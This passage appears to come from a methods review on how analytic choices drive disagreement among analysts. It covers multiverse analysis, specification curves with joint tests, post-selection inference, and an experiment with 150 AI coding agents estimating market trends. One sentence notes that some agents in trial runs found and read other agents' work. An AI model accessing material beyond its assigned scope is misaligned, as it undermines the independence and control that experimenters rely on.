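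*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that quotes the critique at length, notes that the link becomes clear only after the adjustment for discipline. Discipline could have hidden a real effect only if the fields with more pro-immigration researchers favoured methods that produce lower estimates. That is possible, but Auspurg and Brüderl object that the original paper gives no reason to expect it.

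Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. A coding scheme can legitimately produce a category with one team, but a finding that depends on how four of 71 teams are classified is weak evidence even if the coding was correct.

Each side also ran many alternative models. Borjas and Breznau found a significant effect in 88% of 883 models, using a cut-off of 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl found a significant positive effect in only three of 84. The two sides varied different analytic choices, so the percentages reflect what each side considered reasonable as much as they reflect the teams' politics.

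### How much each cause explains

Data preparation is the explanation with the best experimental support. Between the second and third stages of the DACA study, the middle half of estimates narrowed by 40%. If the middle of the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, variance fell by about 64%. Some of the narrowing came from correcting mistakes, and some may have come from practice. The remaining spread of 2.4 points arose among teams with the same file and the same basic design, so modelling choices and errors are the likely sources.

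How much an unclear question adds to disagreement depends on how unclear it is. Specifying the design did not narrow the range of results in the DACA study, but the red-card reanalysis suggests that separating different questions can reduce disagreement. In the welfare study, different estimands probably explain much of the variation within teams, but nobody has measured how much.

Even if Borjas and Breznau are right, belief explains little of the variation in the estimates. Their main regression includes stance, discipline, skills, experience and team size, which together explain only 7% of the variance. A modest effect of belief can still matter if it pushes results in a predictable direction, because averaging over teams with similar views will not remove it.

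These shares cannot be added together because they come from different experiments and their causes overlap. For example, a belief can affect a result by influencing how a team prepares its data or which estimand it chooses. The human studies also lack a record of the models that researchers tried and discarded, so readers cannot tell from a submitted model whether the team chose an unusual specification on principle or found it by searching for a welcome answer.

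## Multiverse analysis: running every defensible combination

Readers can judge an analysis better if they also see the others the analyst could have run. A *multiverse analysis*, like the one of the red-card data, reports the results of every combination of defensible options. Steegen and colleagues coined the term in 2016 and demonstrated the method on a study of fertility, religion and politics.

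### From 270 combinations to 210

In 2013 Kristina Durante and two co-authors reported that, at the fertile point of their menstrual cycle, single women were less religious and preferred Barack Obama to Mitt Romney. Women in relationships showed the opposite pattern. The claim is of an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of fertility depends on relationship status. The evidence came from two surveys, of 275 and 502 women, and only the second included questions about politics.

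Steegen and colleagues began by listing the forks in preparing the data, and then the options at each fork:

| Fork | Options (the original study's choice comes first) | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Which cycle days count as fertile | 7–14, against 17–25; 6–14, against 17–27; 9–17, against 18–25; 8–14, against all other days; 9–17, against all other days | 5 |
| How to date the next period, which fixes the cycle day | add the computed length of the last cycle; add the woman's usual cycle length; use her own forecast | 3 |
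| How to classify women "dating or involved with only one partner" | single; in a relationship; leave them out | 3 |
| Whom to exclude for irregular cycles | nobody; computed length outside 25–35 days; usual length outside 25–35 days | 3 |
| Whom to exclude for uncertain dates | nobody; women unsure of either of their last two start dates | 2 |

Where possible, they took the options from earlier papers by Durante and collaborators, who could hardly call them unreasonable.

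The third step removes combinations that make no sense. The options give 270 combinations, but an analysis should not exclude women by their computed cycle length and then date the next period from their usual length, or the reverse. Each of these two mismatches rules out 30 combinations, which leaves 210. The first survey did not ask women to predict their next period, so it has only 120 combinations. Steegen and colleagues then ran the original test on every version of the data and displayed all the p-values.

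| Outcome | Original p-value | Analyses with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first survey | 0.012 | 6% (7 of 120) |
| Religiosity, second survey | 0.004 | 42% (88 of 210) |
| Fiscal attitudes | not significant | 8% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 57% |

The first religiosity result was one of only seven significant results among 120, and Steegen and colleagues judged it too fragile to take seriously. For most of the other outcomes, the conclusion depends on which options a reader prefers. Steegen and colleagues suggest averaging the p-values as a rough summary, but the average is not a p-value. If there were no effect and the many analyses were unrelated, the average would stay near 0.5 and almost never fall below 0.05. The next section covers a proper joint test.

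A grid with one cell per analysis shows which choices affect the result. For social attitudes, the result depended almost entirely on how to classify the women with one partner. For voting, Steegen and colleagues saw no consistent pattern, although excluding women who were unsure of their dates usually raised the p-value. A smaller sample would raise it even if the effect stayed the same. *IPMAN* charts the same 210 analyses by the size of the interaction instead of the p-value, and ranks that exclusion among the three most important choices, along with those about fertile days and relationship status. The exclusion therefore probably changes the estimate as well as the sample size.

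Researchers can also use these displays to improve the next study. A clearer question about relationships would have removed a fork and cut the second survey's multiverse from 210 analyses to 70. Preregistration stops the data from influencing the choice of path, but it would have left the multiverse at 210 analyses, with readers seeing only one of the results.

### Vibration of effects

Epidemiologists developed a related method that varies the covariates. Patel, Burford and Ioannidis (2015), in *Assessment of vibration of effects due to model specification*, studied how 417 clinical, environmental and physiological variables relate to death in a large American health survey. For each variable, they fitted a model with every possible subset of 13 covariates they had chosen, which made 2¹³ (8,192) models per variable and about 3.4 million in all.

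Each model gives a *hazard ratio*, which compares the death rates of people who differ in the variable of interest. A value of 1 means no difference. Patel and colleagues measure the "vibration" by dividing the 99th percentile of a variable's hazard ratios by the 1st. For example, percentiles of 1.17 and 0.90 would give a vibration of 1.3.

For 31% of the variables, the two percentiles fell on opposite sides of 1, which Patel and colleagues call a Janus effect. One form of vitamin E, for example, was linked to a higher risk of death in some models and a lower risk in others. But a variable with no link to mortality can easily show a Janus effect, because neither percentile has to be statistically significant.

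Klau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the robustness of observational associations to model, measurement and sampling uncertainty*, compared this spread with the spreads from sampling and measurement error. They refitted one model on 1,000 random halves of the data, and then 1,000 times with extra measurement error added to the variables. For three of the four variables they report in detail, measurement error moved the hazard ratio more than either sampling or the choice of covariates. In simulations with up to 200,000 people, sampling mattered less as the sample grew, but measurement error and the choice of covariates still had a noticeable effect, as one would expect from Leamer's argument about *M*.

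*Leveraging vibration of effects analysis for robust discovery* describes a tool that fits millions of such models and identifies the covariates behind conflicting results. Researchers must then work out why those covariates matter. Del Giudice and Gangestad object that Patel and colleagues' 13 covariates include diabetes, heart disease and physical activity. Depending on the variable under study, these may be like last year's grade in the tutoring example, which the analysis needs to adjust for, or like attendance, where adjusting hides part of the effect. In both cases adjusting should change the estimate, and that change isn't evidence that the finding is unstable.

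### Which options belong together

Deciding what to include is the hardest part of a multiverse analysis. Two defensible options may not be interchangeable. *Multicurious*, a guide to the method (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of scoring a behavioural task by the share of correct answers or by a measure that corrects for a person's bias towards one response. Reviewers would accept both scores, but the scores measure different things. Defensible options can also combine badly. For example, an aggressive rule for removing outliers may be fine in general but give unstable results in a small sample with a complicated model.

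Del Giudice and Gangestad propose three criteria for equivalence:

- **Measurement.** The options should measure the concept about equally well. If four blood markers each have a correlation of 0.60 with inflammation and are otherwise unrelated, their average has a correlation of 0.83. A true effect of 0.20 would then appear as about 0.12 with one marker and 0.17 with the average.
- **Effect.** The options should estimate the same quantity, which analyses with different covariates often do not.
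- **Precision.** The options should estimate it about equally precisely. Del Giudice and Gangestad cite a multiverse of 9,216 meta-analyses comparing two drugs, in which some combined five studies and others 42.

Each of their three types of fork, which the first section introduced, calls for different treatment:

| Type | What the analyst knows | What to do | Tutoring example |
|---|---|---|---|
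| E (equivalent) | the options should give practically the same answer | put them all in one multiverse | linear or logistic regression, with both results converted to percentage points |
| N (not equivalent) | one option is better on stated grounds | keep the better one, and run any others separately | whether to adjust for this year's attendance |
| U (uncertain) | nobody can say whether the options are equivalent, or which is better | explore each option in its own multiverse | whether to adjust for a neighbourhood average of family income |

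In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman find these distinctions sensible in theory but hard to apply. They expect Type U to be common, because social scientists are often unsure what causes what. Separate multiverses also soon become unmanageable, because five uncertain forks with two options each would require 32 multiverses.

### How one covariate can reverse an effect

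Treating a Type N fork as Type E can make the results badly misleading. Suppose that each standard deviation of inflammation worsens depression by 0.20 standard deviations, and that both cause fatigue. Fatigue is then a *collider*, a variable that two others influence. Adjusting for it compares people who are equally tired. Those with little inflammation must be tired for another reason, often depression. Among equally tired people, low inflammation therefore goes with more depression, even though inflammation makes depression worse.

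To put numbers on this, let fatigue rise by 0.4 for each unit of inflammation and by 0.6 for each unit of depression. Its correlation with inflammation is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.52, and its correlation with depression is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.68. After adjustment for fatigue, the estimated effect of inflammation is

(0.20 − 0.52 × 0.68) / (1 − 0.52²) = −0.21.

A larger sample would not correct this. If half of a multiverse adjusts for fatigue and the other choices introduce no bias, half of the estimates will lie around 0.20 and half around −0.21, and their average will be near zero. With two such covariates, three quarters of the combinations would include at least one.

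Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated a fuller version with 300 people, four blood markers and a true direct effect of 0.20. They first built a multiverse by mechanically combining 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of covariates and four rules for outliers. The 1,216 estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01, and only 27% were significant. An analyst who took the median as a robust summary would conclude that inflammation has no effect.

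They then sorted the forks by type. Averaging several markers was better than using a single one, treating outliers was better than ignoring them, and the causal assumptions determined whether to adjust for every covariate except fatigue. Fatigue might be a collider or a step by which inflammation causes depression. That made it a Type U fork, so they ran two multiverses of six analyses each. When they didn't adjust for fatigue, all six estimates were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16, a little low because the markers are imperfect. When they did, the estimates lay between −0.04 and 0.01.

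The data could not show which multiverse was right, because the two causal models predict the same pattern of correlations. Del Giudice and Gangestad knew only because they had created the data. Their example also makes the mechanical approach look worse than a careful reader would find it. The median estimate was misleading, but a chart of all 1,216 estimates clearly showed that the sign depended on fatigue.

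### Two sets of 28 analyses

Researchers must judge which combinations are defensible, and that choice is a new researcher degree of freedom. The fertility data show how much it can matter. Two researchers could each publish a multiverse of the religiosity result in the second survey but include different sets of combinations.

One reasons that a woman who is merely dating is single, and that a gap between the fertile days and the comparison days avoids misclassifying women near the boundary. Two of the five definitions of fertile days leave such a gap. The other researcher reasons that a woman involved with one partner is in a relationship, and that every cycle day should count so that no data go to waste. Two other definitions do that. Both researchers include all 14 permitted combinations of the remaining forks, so each has 28 analyses. Counting the p-values in Steegen and colleagues'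 grid gives these results:

| Women with one partner | Gap between fertile and other days | Every cycle day counted |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 27 of 28 | 8 of 28 |
| Left out | 25 of 28 | 5 of 28 |
| In a relationship | 7 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

*Analyses with a p-value of 0.04 or less after rounding. A few others round to 0.05.*

The first researcher can report that the finding held in 27 of 28 analyses, and the second that it held in none. Both would have given a reason for every choice, and both could call the result a robustness check. The five forks allow more than 20,000 different sets, and someone who has seen the grid can choose among them.

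A researcher can also skew the result by adding similar options. Adding three more definitions with a gap, if they behaved like the first two, would raise the overall share of significant results from 42% to about 53% on the same data. Rohrer and colleagues warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most frequent result is the most likely to be true. The share of analyses that reach a result is not the probability that it is true, because the options need not be equally good and a researcher chose how many of each kind to include.

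Researchers have had this dispute over real multiverses. According to Rohrer and colleagues, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed three data sets in 2019 and concluded that teenagers' use of digital technology has at most a small link with their well-being. In 2022 Jean Twenge and co-authors questioned some of their choices, ran their own multiverse on the same data, and found a substantial negative link. Twenge's team looked specifically at girls and social media, so part of the disagreement is about which question to ask.

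The right set also depends on the purpose. Steegen and colleagues wanted to know what Durante's team might plausibly have reported, so it made sense to use that team's own past choices. Those choices are a poor basis for deciding whether fertility affects religiosity. That would require better measures of fertility and relationship status. Rohrer and colleagues, including Gelman, who also coauthored the 2016 paper, think a multiverse works best as a tool for criticism. A multiverse meant to answer a question needs a single estimand, but one meant for criticism can mix estimands if the original researchers might have done so.

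### Defences against a convenient set

Short and colleagues recommend taking the options from a systematic review of the field, a panel of experts, or many independent analysts who each submit a preferred path. The researcher should record every combination left out, with the reason, and preregister the whole multiverse. An application called SMART guides researchers through these decisions and documents them. Short and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguards also require choices, such as which papers to review and what threshold counts as equivalent. Preregistration is also less convincing when the data are public and the researcher may already have explored them.

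Del Giudice and Gangestad respond to the worry about cherry-picking by requiring analysts to defend each judgement about whether options are equivalent with evidence or theory. In their simulation, they suspected that the fourth blood marker was poor because its correlations with the other three were below 0.1, while those three had correlations of about 0.3 with one another. They did not look at how well it predicted depression, so the check could not favour the result they wanted. Rohrer and colleagues doubt that everyone will be so careful. They say that without preregistration, researchers might call options equivalent when that suits the result, or leave an unhelpful multiverse out of the paper.

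Another safeguard is to have someone judge the options before any results exist. Gao and Xiao (2026) use separate AI agents for this in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (see "Detecting and correcting a selected analysis"). Publishing every result with the choices that produced it also lets readers remove the options they reject and recount, as in the table above, although they cannot add results for options the researcher never ran.

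## Specification curves and their joint test

*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) proposed a method in which the researcher lists the admissible specifications, charts their estimates in order of size, and then tests the whole set at once. If 9 of 12 defensible analyses find a significant effect, the test can show how often that many would do so if there were no effect, which a multiverse analysis cannot show.

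### Drawing and reading the curve

A specification belongs in the set if it is a sensible test of the theory, is statistically valid, and does not duplicate another. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015), the working paper that introduced the method, illustrates duplication with the choice between transforming a variable to log(*x* + 1) and to log(*x* + 1.1). Either is fine, but including both counts one choice twice. Excluding duplicates limits the padding described in the previous section, though someone still has to judge what counts as a duplicate.

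Simonsohn and colleagues don't expect researchers to agree on which specifications belong in the set, but they want to separate two kinds of dispute. If two researchers accept the same specifications but report different ones, publishing the whole curve ends the disagreement. More data analysis will not help when they accept different specifications because they hold different theories.

The chart has two panels. The upper one shows each estimate as a dot, from the smallest on the left to the largest on the right. The lower one has a row for every option, with a mark under each estimate that used it. Suppose the city in the tutoring example assigns places by lottery, and the analyst considers two outcomes, three exclusion rules, and whether to adjust for last year's grade. The 12 specifications might give this curve, with numbers in place of the dots in the upper panel:

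| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate (points) | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Significant | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Outcome: first sitting | | | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Outcome: first sitting or resit | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | | | |
| No covariate | ● | ● | ● | | | | ● | ● | | ● | | |
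| Last year's grade | | | | ● | ● | ● | | | ● | | ● | ● |
| Exclude nobody | | ● | | ● | | | ● | | ● | | | |
| Exclude pupils who moved | | | ● | | | ● | | | | ● | | ● |
| Exclude those and the privately tutored | ● | | | | ● | | | ● | | | ● | |

The marks for the two outcomes form separate blocks along the curve, so the choice of outcome affects the estimates most. The exclusion rules hardly affect them, since the marks for those rules are scattered.

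### The joint test, step by step

The test compares the real curve with curves from data in which the effect is known to be zero.

1. Run every specification on the real data and record three numbers: the median estimate, the share of estimates that are significant in the *dominant direction* (the sign most of them have), and a combined *Z*, which adds up the specifications' *z*-scores and divides by the square root of how many there are.
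2. Make a data set in which the null hypothesis holds. If a lottery assigned the treatment, shuffle the treatment column, so that each pupil gets another pupil's label.
3. Run every specification on the shuffled data and record the same three numbers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 500.
5. For each of the three numbers, the p-value is the share of shuffled data sets that came out at least as extreme as the real one.

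In the tutoring curve, 9 of the 12 estimates are significant, all in the same direction. If 2 of 500 shuffled data sets have at least 9 significant estimates in the same direction, the joint p-value is 2/500, or 0.004. Because that count is so small, the p-value from an unlimited number of shuffles might be anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.014, so it would be better to run a few thousand shuffles.

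Shuffling breaks the link between tutoring and passing but preserves everything else, including the resemblance between the specifications. It also protects against specifications whose own p-values are wrong. In a simulation by Simonsohn and colleagues, single Poisson regressions fitted to unsuitable data gave false positives more than 40% of the time, compared with about 5% for the joint test, which used resampling.

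If tutoring wasn't assigned by lottery, shuffling it would also break its real link with last year's grades. The researcher instead subtracts the estimated effect from the outcome of everyone who was treated, so that the effect in the adjusted data is exactly zero, and then creates new samples by drawing people at random with replacement. R-universe's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a software guide for the method, notes that this requires models that are linear in the outcome. If the estimated effect is 6 percentage points, a tutored pupil's pass changes from 1 to 0.94, but logistic regression requires each outcome to be 0 or 1.

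### Why counting significant results is not enough

If the 12 tests were independent and tutoring did nothing, the chance of nine or more significant results would be about 1 in 2.7 billion. But the tests use the same pupils, so a lucky draw that makes one significant tends to make the others significant too. If all 12 were practically the same analysis, they would all be significant together 5% of the time, even if tutoring did nothing. Readers therefore can't judge how surprising the result is from the count alone.

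The combined *Z* has the same problem. With *k* specifications, it has a standard deviation under the null hypothesis of

√(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

if every pair of *z*-scores has correlation *r*. Suppose each of the 12 has a *z*-score of 2.1, which on its own gives a p-value of 0.036. The combined *Z* is 12 × 2.1 / √12, or 7.3. Treating the analyses as independent would make the p-value less than one in a trillion. With a correlation of 0.5 the standard deviation is 2.55 and the p-value is 0.004, and with a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.02. Nobody knows the correlations in advance, and in practice they differ from pair to pair, so the test gets them from the shuffled data.

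Some simple ways of combining p-values are valid no matter how the analyses are correlated. One is to double the average p-value, but here that would give a joint p-value of 0.07, even though all 12 analyses were significant. *Global p-Values in Multi-Design Studies* (2025) notes that such methods often have little power.

### Hurricanes with feminine names

In 2014 Kiju Jung and co-authors reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people find the names less threatening and take fewer precautions. The journal then published four conflicting critiques. Critics proposed adding a term involving storm damage in one and leaving damage out altogether in another.

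Simonsohn and colleagues reanalyzed the hurricane data with 1,728 specifications. They varied which extreme storms to drop, how to measure a name's femininity, which regression to use, which variables to adjust for, and whether femininity should matter for all storms or mainly for severe ones. Jung's team had dropped Katrina and Audrey, the two deadliest storms, after running the regressions with them included.

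The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more for a feminine name. Nearly all were positive, but only 37 were significant. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms 500 times, and 425 of the shuffled data sets had at least 37 significant results, for a p-value of 0.85. They did the same for an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had sent employers fictitious CVs under randomly assigned names:

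| Claim | Median estimate | Estimates with the dominant sign | Significant in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names cause more deaths | 1.63 deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.85) |
| Distinctively Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 points (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Applicants with those names gain less from a better CV | 2.0 points (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

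*The working paper used the share of estimates with the dominant sign where the later version uses the combined Z.*

The middle column shows that agreement in sign can be weak evidence. All 90 estimates of the callback gap had the same sign, but the p-value for that agreement is 0.125. Simonsohn and colleagues count ties as half, so all 90 estimates must also have shared a sign in a quarter of the shuffled data sets, where names had no effect. The evidence of discrimination comes from the size of the estimates and how many were significant.

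The joint test also requires a choice of statistic. In the last row, one statistic is significant and two are not, so a researcher who chose among them after seeing the results would be p-hacking the joint test. Researchers can avoid this by naming the statistic in advance.

The shuffling in the hurricane test assumes that any storm could have received any name, but forecasters began mixing male and female names for Atlantic storms only in 1979. A difference in deadliness between older and newer storms could therefore look like an effect of names, or hide one, and only some of the specifications adjust for year. A non-significant result from fewer than 100 storms also cannot rule out a modest effect. However, *Which Data to Meta-Analyze, and How?* (2022) cites a later study with a much broader data set that also found no support for the original claim.

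### Teenagers and digital technology

In Orben and Przybylski's 2019 study of teenagers, the joint test was significant, but the argument continued. *Improving Transparency*, the version in Orben's doctoral thesis, covers 355,358 adolescents in three surveys. The specifications differed in which questions measured well-being, which measured technology use, and whether the model included a set of control variables. The British survey allowed 604 million combinations, of which Orben ran 20,004.

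| Median association with well-being | Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | Monitoring the Future (US) | Millennium Cohort Study (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All specifications | −0.035 | −0.005 | −0.032 |
| Television only | −0.012 | 0.002 on weekdays, 0.008 at weekends | −0.043 |
| Social media only | not asked separately | −0.031 | −0.056 |
| With control variables | −0.034 | 0.001 | −0.005 |
| Without control variables | −0.035 | −0.013 | −0.068 |

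*Standard deviations of well-being per standard deviation of technology use.*

Orben ran the resampling version of the joint test 500 times for each survey. No resampled data set matched the real one on any of the three statistics, so technology use and well-being are almost certainly related in these data. But with samples this large, even a trivial association is significant. Orben therefore emphasised that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and compared this association with others. In the British survey, wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with well-being than technology use did (−0.061 against −0.042). In the Youth Risk survey, eating potatoes had a negative association nearly as strong as that of technology use. Orben concluded that the effects were probably too small to justify a change in policy.

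*Underestimating digital media harm* (Twenge, Haidt and colleagues, 2020) disputed this in the journal that had published the study. One of the two objections that Twenge's review of the same year, *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012*, makes to studies reporting small associations is that several of them count television, which has a weaker link with well-being than digital media and which teenagers have been watching less since 2010. The table supports this for the American surveys. In the Youth Risk survey, the association doubles to −0.071 when only electronic devices count. In the British survey, however, television has a more negative association than the overall median.

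Twenge's other objection is that some studies control for variables through which technology might cause harm, such as attitudes to school. Orben's controls include those attitudes and closeness to parents. Adjusting for these could hide part of the harm, like adjusting for attendance in the tutoring study. In the British data, the controls shrink the association from −0.068 to −0.005. But the larger figure is not the true effect either, because it also reflects differences in family income and other things that should be held constant.

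A third objection comes from a dispute over a related study by Orben and Przybylski, which used time diaries. In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) argue that a linear correlation obscures a curved relationship, and that heavy users of social media were twice as likely to be depressed as light users. The 2019 study also used only linear specifications and did not analyze girls separately, so its specification curve could not have shown a curved relationship or one specific to girls.

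Heavy use can be associated with twice the risk of depression and still explain very little of the variation in it. Suppose 4% of teenagers are heavy users, and 20% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of other teenagers. Heavy use then explains only 0.4% of the variation in depression, but few parents of a heavy user would be reassured by that figure, because their child's risk is still doubled.

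In a published reply, Orben and Przybylski again compare technology use with listening to music. In the thesis, the negative link between music and well-being in Monitoring the Future is more than 30 times as strong as the link for technology. Such comparisons help readers judge the size of the link, and they make it hard to treat every negative correlation as a danger. They are weak evidence about harm, however, because unhappy teenagers may listen to more music, and nobody has established what causes either correlation.

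Semken and Rossell (2022) argue more generally that using a specification curve for inference can produce severe bias and false positives when it includes models with the wrong covariates, and can hide differences between kinds of technology use. The 2019 study is their main example. Jonathan Haidt, writing on After Babel, argues that social media changed life for a whole generation, including teenagers who don't use it. If he is right, comparing heavier with lighter users will understate the harm in every specification.

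The debate has since shifted to other data. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) respond to the criticism that they diluted a recent harm by combining years, ages, countries and technologies, and deny that they reported all years combined. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that the harm is large enough to show up across whole populations. The joint test could not have settled this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which quantity to estimate and how large it is, and the joint test only evaluates the hypothesis that the effect is zero in every specification.

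### What a significant joint test permits

From a significant joint test, a researcher can conclude that the effect is not zero in at least one specification. In a well-run lottery, that means tutoring affected at least one of the outcomes. It means less in observational data. Pupils in the original tutoring study chose whether to sign up, so with enough pupils, the specifications that adjusted for nothing would make the joint test significant even if tutoring did nothing.

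The test also doesn't show that the specifications agree with each other. *Robustness?*, a working paper for economists, proposes a separate test for that. This test calculates the smallest tolerance within which the estimates count as equivalent, taking into account that they come from the same data.

The joint test also does not show that any particular specification is significant. Suppose tutoring helps some pupils pass an exam at the first sitting, but those pupils would otherwise have passed the resit. Tutoring then has no effect on whether pupils pass at "first sitting or resit", but the joint test should still detect an effect because more pupils pass the first time. An analyst who singles out a significant result for "first sitting or resit" would be reporting a false positive, and the joint test does not limit how often that happens. It limits false positives only when every specification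 has a true effect of zero, which statisticians call *weak* control of the error rate.

### Which specifications survive

Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2024), in *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)*, provide *strong* control, which means that the chance of wrongly declaring even one specification significant stays at about 5%, regardless of which specifications have a real effect.

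Their method starts by measuring how much each person contributes to the result. In a simple linear model, pupil *i* contributes

(*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)

where *x* is tutoring, *y* is the outcome, and the hats mark what the covariates alone would predict. If tutored pupils do better than predicted, most contributions are positive and their sum is large. If tutoring does nothing, the contributions should roughly cancel, and reversing the signs of a random half or so of them should make no systematic difference. PIMA reverses signs at random many times and recalculates the sum for every specification. A pupil whose sign flips in one specification flips in all of them, which preserves the correlations between the analyses. Because the method never alters the outcome itself, it also works for logistic and Poisson regression.

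To decide which specifications are significant, the analyst can record the largest standardised sum across all 12 specifications after each round of flips. If this maximum exceeds 2.7 in 5% of the rounds, a single specification needs a statistic above 2.7, instead of the usual 1.96, to be significant. For 12 unrelated analyses, the threshold would be about 2.86. If two of the nine nominally significant tutoring results pass the 2.7 threshold, the analyst may report either as significant, even after seeing all 12. The other seven can contribute to the joint test but are not individually significant.

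PIMA can also give a lower limit on how many specifications have a non-zero effect, without identifying them. This limit can be more informative when many results are moderately strong and none stands out. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) extends the method to grouped data, such as pupils within schools. The extended method reduces each group to a summary figure, such as the estimated effect within one school, then flips the signs of the groups' contributions instead of the individuals'.

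The guarantee holds only if the analyst fixes the set of reasonable specifications before running any of them. Someone who tries 100 and submits the best 12 to PIMA gets a threshold that corrects for only 12. The same condition applies to curves built from AI analysts' runs (see "Detecting and correcting a selected analysis"). PIMA also cannot fix a specification that omits an important covariate, because confounding produces a nonzero association even when the true effect is zero. It corrects p-values but not estimates, so an analyst who picks the most impressive surviving specification will still, on average, exaggerate the effect.

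## AI analysts given the same data also disagree

Many-analyst studies with human analysts are slow and expensive, but anyone can now run a hundred AI analysts on one data set in about a day. In the main experiments below, nobody told the AI analysts what to find or believe, yet they still disagreed, mostly over the same kinds of choices that human analysts disagree about.

### What an agent does with a file

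An AI analyst, or agent, starts with written instructions and a folder of data. It writes a command, the computer runs it, and the agent reads the output before writing the next one. In this way the agent looks through the data, writes code to clean it, fixes whatever fails, fits a statistical model and drafts a report. In the 150-agent experiment described next, the typical agent took 66 such turns and 53 minutes to produce its first report.

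Chance plays a part because a language model writes one word fragment at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it gives all the possible next fragments. Suppose an agent is about to define trading volume, and the model gives "dollars" a probability of 60% and "shares" 40%. Two identical agents will then choose differently 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and everything they do afterwards builds on that choice. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the model draws less likely fragments. At zero, it should always choose the most likely one, but tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change the choice when two fragments are almost equally likely.

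### 150 agents and six market trends

Gao and Xiao (2026) based their study, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, on the finance experiment with 164 human teams. They ran 150 agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, 100 on the Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 on the larger Opus 4.6. Each agent had to estimate six yearly trends from ten years of trades and quotes, about 7 billion rows, for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Gao and Xiao isolated the agents from one another because, in trial runs, some had found and read other agents' work. The experiment cost $1,558, while the human study took about 27 person-years.

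| Yearly trend in | Median estimate | Width of middle half | Most influential fork | Variance it explains | Width of middle half within each option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.1 | 2.4 | which measure; signed or absolute values | about 17% each | 1.5 to 2.7 |
| Quoted spread | −6.2 | 0.4 | logarithms or original units | 88% | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| Realised spread | 4.8 | 5.3 | how to weight trades | 14% | 1.3 to 3.3 |
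| Trading volume | 5.8 | 10.7 | dollars or shares | 95% | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Volatility | 3.1 | 0.5 | logarithms or original units | 21% | 0.005 to 0.1 |
| Price impact | −10.3 | 10.3 | which measure | 62% | 1.4 to 2.6 |

*Percentage change per year, before any feedback. For efficiency, the last column separates the agents by measure. For price impact, it leaves out six agents who used a third measure.*

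The 60% in the example above is a real figure. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a fall of about 4.6%. Both results were correct, because dollar volume is the number of shares traded times their price, and the price rose by roughly the difference. The instructions asked only whether "daily trading volume" had changed, so the two groups answered different questions. The 95% therefore measures how vague the question was. The instructions did define the measure for the quoted spread, and all 150 agents found a fall.

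Choices can matter in combination even when the table shows a low percentage for each one. For market efficiency, no single fork explains more than 17% of the variance. But among agents who used autocorrelation (how well one price movement predicts the next), the middle half of results was only 0.02 to 0.34 points wide within groups that also made the same choices about signs and time intervals. Looking at one fork at a time misses such combinations, as it did in the immigration study.

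Opposite signs can also make the disagreement look larger than it is. Agents who used the absolute size of the autocorrelation found a typical rise of 1.6% a year, and those who kept its sign found a fall of 0.6%. If an autocorrelation goes from −0.02 to −0.04, its signed value falls and its absolute value rises, but both changes mean that prices have moved further from a random walk.

Even so, the agents' estimates varied widely. In Gao and Xiao's later paper, the middle half of the estimates spanned more than three times the typical agent's standard error for four of the six trends. Sampling error alone would produce a span of 1.35 times the standard error.

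The two models tended to use different methods. To measure efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation, while every Opus agent chose a variance ratio, which compares price movements over shorter and longer periods. For the quoted spread, 90% of Sonnet agents worked in the original units, while 86% of Opus agents took logarithms. The later paper attributes much of the disagreement to such differences between models, but for the five trends with a published figure, the choice of AI model explains only 2% to 45% of the variance. Chance variation among agents running the same model matters at least as much. For example, the 100 Sonnet agents had identical instructions but split evenly between measuring in dollars and measuring in shares.

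### Reviews changed the answers, and examples changed them together

Each agent then received written reviews from two AI reviewers and revised its report. In the revisions, 42% of the agents changed a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year. But the spread of estimates did not narrow for any of the six trends. The agents had received different criticisms, so they moved in different directions.

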